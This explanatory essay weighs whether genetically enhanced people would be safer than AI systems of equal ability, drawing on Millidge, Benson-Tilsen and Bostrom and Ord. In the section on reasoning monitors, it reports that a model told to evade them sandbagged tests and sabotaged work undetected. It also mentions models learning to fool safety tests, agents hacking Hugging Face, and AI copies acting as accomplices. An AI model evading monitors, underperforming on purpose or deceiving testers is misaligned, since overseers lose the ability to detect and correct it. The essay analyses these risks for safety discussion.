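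## Whether enhanced people would be safer than machines

Even if a pause lasted until the first enhanced children grew up, everyone else would have to live with people whose work they could not fully check. Advocates of enhancement think this would be much less dangerous than living with machines of the same ability. Beren Millidge, who expects enhanced people to arrive decades after AGI, thinks they would be harder to make safe than machines, because nobody can inspect or correct a person the way a developer can inspect or correct a program.

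### What an enhanced person would share with others

Yudkowsky's argument that nearly everyone must have the same complex abilities should also hold for complex emotions such as love, guilt and pity. The woman at 7 SD would have only genetic variants that people already carry, so she would probably feel these emotions too. She would also need food and breathable air, so even as a tyrant she would want a habitable planet, and probably some living subjects. A machine might need neither, and any concern it had for people would have to come from its training.

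Enhanced children would also grow up slowly among other people. Parents and teachers would have nearly twenty years to notice that a child was cruel or dishonest, and for much of that time adults could easily stop her. Millidge accepts that this is an advantage. Once the first children were born, society would know it had 10 to 20 years to prepare and could watch how they behaved.

The woman couldn't copy herself, either. If the company's program had a terrible goal, all 5,000 copies would share it, whereas enhanced people would differ from one another. If each of 150 enhanced people had a 1% chance of being dangerous, which is close to common estimates of the share of adults who are psychopaths, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was dangerous but practically no chance that most were. If the program also had a 1% chance of being dangerous, there would be a 1% chance that every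 copy was dangerous and a 99% chance that none were.

Which of these is worse depends on what one dangerous person can do alone. If she could release a deadly virus before anyone noticed, the 150 people would be the greater risk. If she needed many helpers, the other 149 could probably stop her.

Enhanced people could still become numerous. Companies spend roughly $1 trillion a year on data centres. Millidge calculates that the same amount would pay for 10 million enhanced children a year at $100,000 each, about as many children as are born in China annually. But each child would be a separate person who could disagree with the others.

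### What developers can do to a program

Millidge thinks human nature is a reason to worry about enhanced people. Alignment researchers fear that an AI might seek power, or behave well during training so that people will trust it later. Humans are already known to do such things. They want status and power, some of them plot and betray, and power often makes them worse.

He then lists six ways in which developers have more control over an AI. They know how it learns and what its training rewarded, even if they don't understand everything it has learned. They can read its reasoning, perhaps without the AI detecting it. They choose the data it learns from. They can pause it, restore an earlier version, or run different tests on copies that start from the same point. They can change its weights directly. Once they have one safe set of weights, every copy is safe, whereas parents and teachers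 would have to succeed with each enhanced child separately.

Millidge thinks choosing genes for good character would not help much. A laboratory would need to know how DNA affects honesty or kindness in people unlike any it had studied, and each experiment would take twenty years because a child would have to grow up. Researchers also could not simply delete the failures. Millidge asks what society would do if 10% of a group turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. He mentions execution, life imprisonment and forced re-education, and considers all of them steps towards dystopia.

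Being able to retrain a program is very valuable if training usually goes well, but much less so if it usually goes badly. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one, and the company retrains from the start whenever the test flags a model. If 20% of training runs produce a dangerous model, only about 2% of the models that pass will be dangerous. That share rises to nearly half if 90% of runs produce a dangerous model, and to about nine in ten if 99% do. Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen think that present methods would almost always go wrong with a sufficiently powerful AI, so the option of trying again does little to reassure them. Millidge himself notes that a model that finally passes may only have learned to fool the test.

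### Reasoning that became harder to read

Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that this monitoring had become harder. Astra had more control over what it wrote than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and its acts of sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in innocent-looking text.

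OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That result alone can't show that Astra behaved better, because a model that misbehaved just as often but hid it twice as well would also get half as many flags. But the evasion appeared mostly when testers asked for it, and Astra also did better in OpenAI's other tests, so the improvement may well be real.

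Some safety experts worry more about future models. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes their alarm at Astra's "looped" design, in which the model can pass its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes anything. They fear that other companies will extend the technique until models do all their reasoning in a form no human can read. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

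Millidge had anticipated models that reason in numbers instead of words. He thinks researchers could still decode much of this reasoning, for example by feeding the numbers to a copy of the model and asking it to explain them. OpenAI's findings weaken this part of his comparison but don't reverse it, because nobody can read a person's reasoning at all. Brain scanners pick up only simple things, and people know when they are being scanned. Judging people by what they say doesn't work well either. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined studies with more than 24,000 participants and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

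Millidge concludes that if developers can't align software, which they control so closely, nobody has any hope of aligning enhanced people. This follows only if enhanced people would need as much correction as machines. Societies have never been able to read people's minds, pause them or restore them to an earlier state. They have managed without these controls because most people want to get along with others, and because laws and rivals restrain the rest.

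He replies that human values are nothing special. They come mostly from culture and language, he argues, and language models already understand them well. But understanding a value doesn't guarantee acting on it. A con man understands honesty, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong. Alignment researchers have yet to solve the problem of training a model to act on the values it can describe. Advocates of enhancement, for their part, lack evidence that laws and rivals could restrain enhanced people, because they have only ever had to restrain people of roughly ordinary ability.

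### Problems with only one attempt

In the essay he published as tsvibt in November 2025, Benson-Tilsen makes an argument that doesn't require enhanced people to be especially kind. He argues that doing good in a difficult field takes more understanding than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Making a pile of nuclear material melt down is easier than getting useful power from it. Extra ideas should therefore help people who want good outcomes more than people who don't care.

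He thinks this matters most for problems that allow only one attempt, and he and Yudkowsky believe alignment is one of them. People who are just trying to build AGI can fail repeatedly and learn from each failure.

Suppose a careless team makes 14 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, and a careful team makes one attempt with the same chance. If enhancement doubles the chance per attempt to 10%, the careful team's chance of success rises from 5% to 10%, and the careless team's chance of succeeding at least once rises from 51% to 77%. The careful team gains more in proportion, as Benson-Tilsen says, but the careless team gains 26 percentage points and the careful team gains 5. For enhancement to make the world safer, it would have to help the careful team much more than the careless one, or lead the careless team to stop.

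Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement might help AI researchers see the danger in their own work. Someone who has played with exponential growth since childhood is frightened by the first thousand cases of a pandemic, when most people are not, and more able researchers might recognize the risks of AI in the same way. Researchers would also find it harder to believe that their critics didn't understand the technology if people plainly cleverer than them kept warning them. This may be too hopeful, because people can see a danger and carry on if they expect rivals to go ahead anyway. The head of Anthropic has called for a slower pace, but the company is still building more powerful models.

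### The reversal test

His shortest argument uses a test for objections to enhancement that Bostrom and Ord proposed in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Anyone who thinks that raising people's intelligence would do more harm than good is asked whether lowering it would do more good than harm. If they oppose both changes, they are claiming that the present level happens to be better than any level near it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so they should give a reason for it. If they have none, they may simply prefer what they are used to. In one experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers gave each student a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then offered to swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had, although chance should have given about half of them the gift they liked less.

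People can pass the test by showing that a change would cause more disruption than it is worth. Bostrom and Ord imagine making everyone four inches taller. This would have no obvious benefit, and people would need new clothes, vehicles and buildings, so it makes sense to leave height alone even if the present average isn't ideal. Opponents of enhancement can make the same argument about intelligence, since schools and laws suit people as they are. Bostrom and Ord answer that society would have to adapt only once and would benefit permanently.

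They add a second test to account for the difficulty of adjusting. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and everyone takes a permanent enhancement that exactly makes up for it. Years later, the poison starts to disappear, so people will gradually become more intelligent than they have ever been. Hardly anyone would put the poison back to prevent this. Yet the result is the same as if people had enhanced themselves without any poison, including the difficulty of adjusting.

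Benson-Tilsen applies the first test to the danger from AI. He says that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger and that the present level is unlikely to be the safest one, so making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. His first step is doubtful. If everyone lost 15 IQ points, the share of people above 145 on today's scale would fall from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 32,000, and AI research would surely slow down. Someone can therefore believe, without any bias, that this danger rises with intelligence, and might still oppose lowering intelligence because they want cures for diseases. Bostrom and Ord asked whether enhancement would be good overall, and the test is more convincing for that question than for a single risk.

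The tests also work better for small changes. In the poison story, everyone recovers gradually and by a small amount. Bostrom and Ord suggest repeating the story until average intelligence is far higher than today's, but this only supports raising everyone step by step. It provides much weaker support for adding a few thousand people at 7 SD within one generation. Bostrom and Ord admit that the test is less conclusive when the change is very large, and Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that it is useful in fewer cases than they think.

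In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026), Benson-Tilsen offers a good reply to his own argument. Whatever ability societies have to control dangerous technologies is adapted to people as they are now. A rapid change in intelligence, in either direction, could disrupt that ability, even if the present level is far from the best. This is a strong reason to enhance people slowly, but only a weak reason not to enhance them at all.

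### More people who could build dangerous AI

Benson-Tilsen wrote the second essay to look for reasons that might convince him enhancement is harmful. He doesn't believe all of them as stated, but says some give him pause.

His most direct worry is that many enhanced people would choose to work on AI, because it offers hard puzzles, money and status. Governments can find and limit the largest training runs, which need huge data centres. They would struggle to control theoretical research, which people can do on ordinary computers. This research depends more on rare ideas than large training runs do, so enhancement would speed it up more. Explaining the danger to voters and negotiating treaties mostly take time, and a few geniuses would not make them much faster.

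Enhancement could do harm even if it sped up AI research and alignment research equally. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, dangerous AI would still come first, in 10 years instead of 20. To reverse the order, enhancement would have to speed up alignment research more than twice as much as AI research. Benson-Tilsen lists reasons to expect it to speed up AI research more. Alignment research is harder to divide among many people, as MIRI once feared, because each of them first has to understand why earlier ideas failed. It may also depend more on patience, humility and wisdom. And it may benefit only from extremely able people, while AI research also benefits from moderately able ones.

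If he is right about that last point, the size of an enhancement programme matters. The earlier example of 100,000 children with an average gain of 65 points would produce about 150 people above 7 SD and about 93,000 with IQs above 145. Commenters on the essay made rough estimates of how many people worldwide are already above 145, ending at 6 or 7 million. The programme would raise that number by only 1 or 2%, while creating a group at 7 SD that probably doesn't exist today. Enhancing hundreds of millions of people would produce far more people at 7 SD, but it would also greatly increase the supply of ordinary AI researchers.

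One commenter drew a gloomier conclusion from these figures, arguing that the ability to see what matters most may have little to do with IQ, since almost none of those millions are trying to reduce the danger from AI. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking about this but expected enhancement to remain valuable. The commenter's evidence is suggestive at best, because very few people of any ability work on any one problem, and able people mostly go where there are jobs.

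### Rich families and rival states

The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* warns that heritable changes could bring new forms of inequality, discrimination and conflict. The centre campaigns against such changes, but its warning is plausible. Suppose only the richest 1% used enhancement, and their children would otherwise have had average scores. If enhancement raised those children's IQs by 15 points, they would make up about 15% of people with IQs above 145, and if it raised them by 45 points, nearly 80%. They would also inherit the money and connections that the woman in the opening example lacks.

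Bostrom and Ord apply their test here too, asking whether the world would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage. If not, opponents of enhancement should explain why making the rich more able would be worse than leaving them as they are. They also ask whether, when only the elite could read, it would have been better if nobody had learned to.

*Neoliberalising bioethics* criticises Bostrom and Ord for treating opposition to enhancement as a preference for the known over the new, when many opponents worry about distribution and social justice. The criticism has some force, because although damaging the brains of the rich would be a pointless harm, an enhanced elite might still use its ability to stop others from catching up. Bostrom and Ord do say that selling enhancement at an affordable price through public health care might be better than leaving it to the market.

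A government could also gain an advantage over others by enhancing its own people and keeping the method to itself. Benson-Tilsen worries that rival states might then hurry to build AGI to avoid falling behind. A regime that forced people to use enhancement might also force them to do AI research. Even in a free country, the first enhanced people might form a close community. They could then make the same mistakes and stop noticing one another's, while everyone else trusted them too much.

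*Biological superintelligence* considers two safeguards: enhancing only moral and trustworthy people, or making enhancement available to as many people as possible. Benson-Tilsen thinks the first is largely unworkable and morally fraught. It would be impossible for embryos, which have no record of good behaviour. He prefers wide access because most people don't want anyone to build dangerous AI, and a more able majority could better control a reckless minority. A commenter replied that wide access would be almost like giving nuclear weapons to lots of people. Benson-Tilsen's majority could protect everyone if defending against dangerous technology is easier than using it, but adding more law-abiding people would not help much if attacking is easier.

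### Values that change

The same commenter thinks enhancing an adult could change her more than any psychedelic drug, so the difficulty would be preserving her values and character. A child enhanced as an embryo has no earlier values to lose, but she may acquire unusual ones. Benson-Tilsen suggests that the first parents to use a controversial technology might be unusually willing to break rules, or might expect their children to serve a cause. The children could also grow up bitter if other people persecuted them, or become overconfident if everyone admired them.

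He also worries that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser, like giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. In his first essay, he answered that wisdom and good judgement are difficult mental tasks, so greater intelligence should help. The finding that intelligent people show almost as much myside bias as others suggests that intelligence may not help much.

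Millidge adds that values drift even when nobody changes people's genes. Most past societies would be shocked by what people believe today, and people today might be equally shocked by what enhanced people came to believe. Some would call that moral progress, but Millidge points out that a machine whose values had drifted could say the same. Developers could at least stop a program's values from drifting by freezing its weights, which would be good if those values were right at the time and terrible if they weren't.

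### A person and a program of equal ability

These writers all think the danger a mind poses depends on more than its intelligence. They also consider its aims, how many copies of it exist, how fast it thinks and how well others can oversee it. The woman and the company's program could differ in all four ways even if they had exactly the same raw intelligence.

The woman starts with human feelings and the program with whatever its training gave it, but the company can change the program's aims more easily than hers. If both turned out to be dangerous, the program could use its own copies as accomplices, while the woman would have to rely on other people. If she needed 700 of them and each had only a 1% chance of informing on her, the chance that nobody did would be less than 1 in 1,000.

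The program's makers have the advantage in oversight, at least for now, but the number and speed of the copies offset much of it. Even if a reviewer could check the copies' reasoning 100 times as fast as a human expert could produce it, the company would need 500 full-time reviewers to keep up with 50,000 years of work a year. It could use other AIs as reviewers, but it would have to trust them.

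A single copy of the program that ran at human speed and reasoned in plain language might be safer than the woman, if its makers had given it decent aims. But the company has little reason to run the program that way, because it would lose most of the work it built the program to do.
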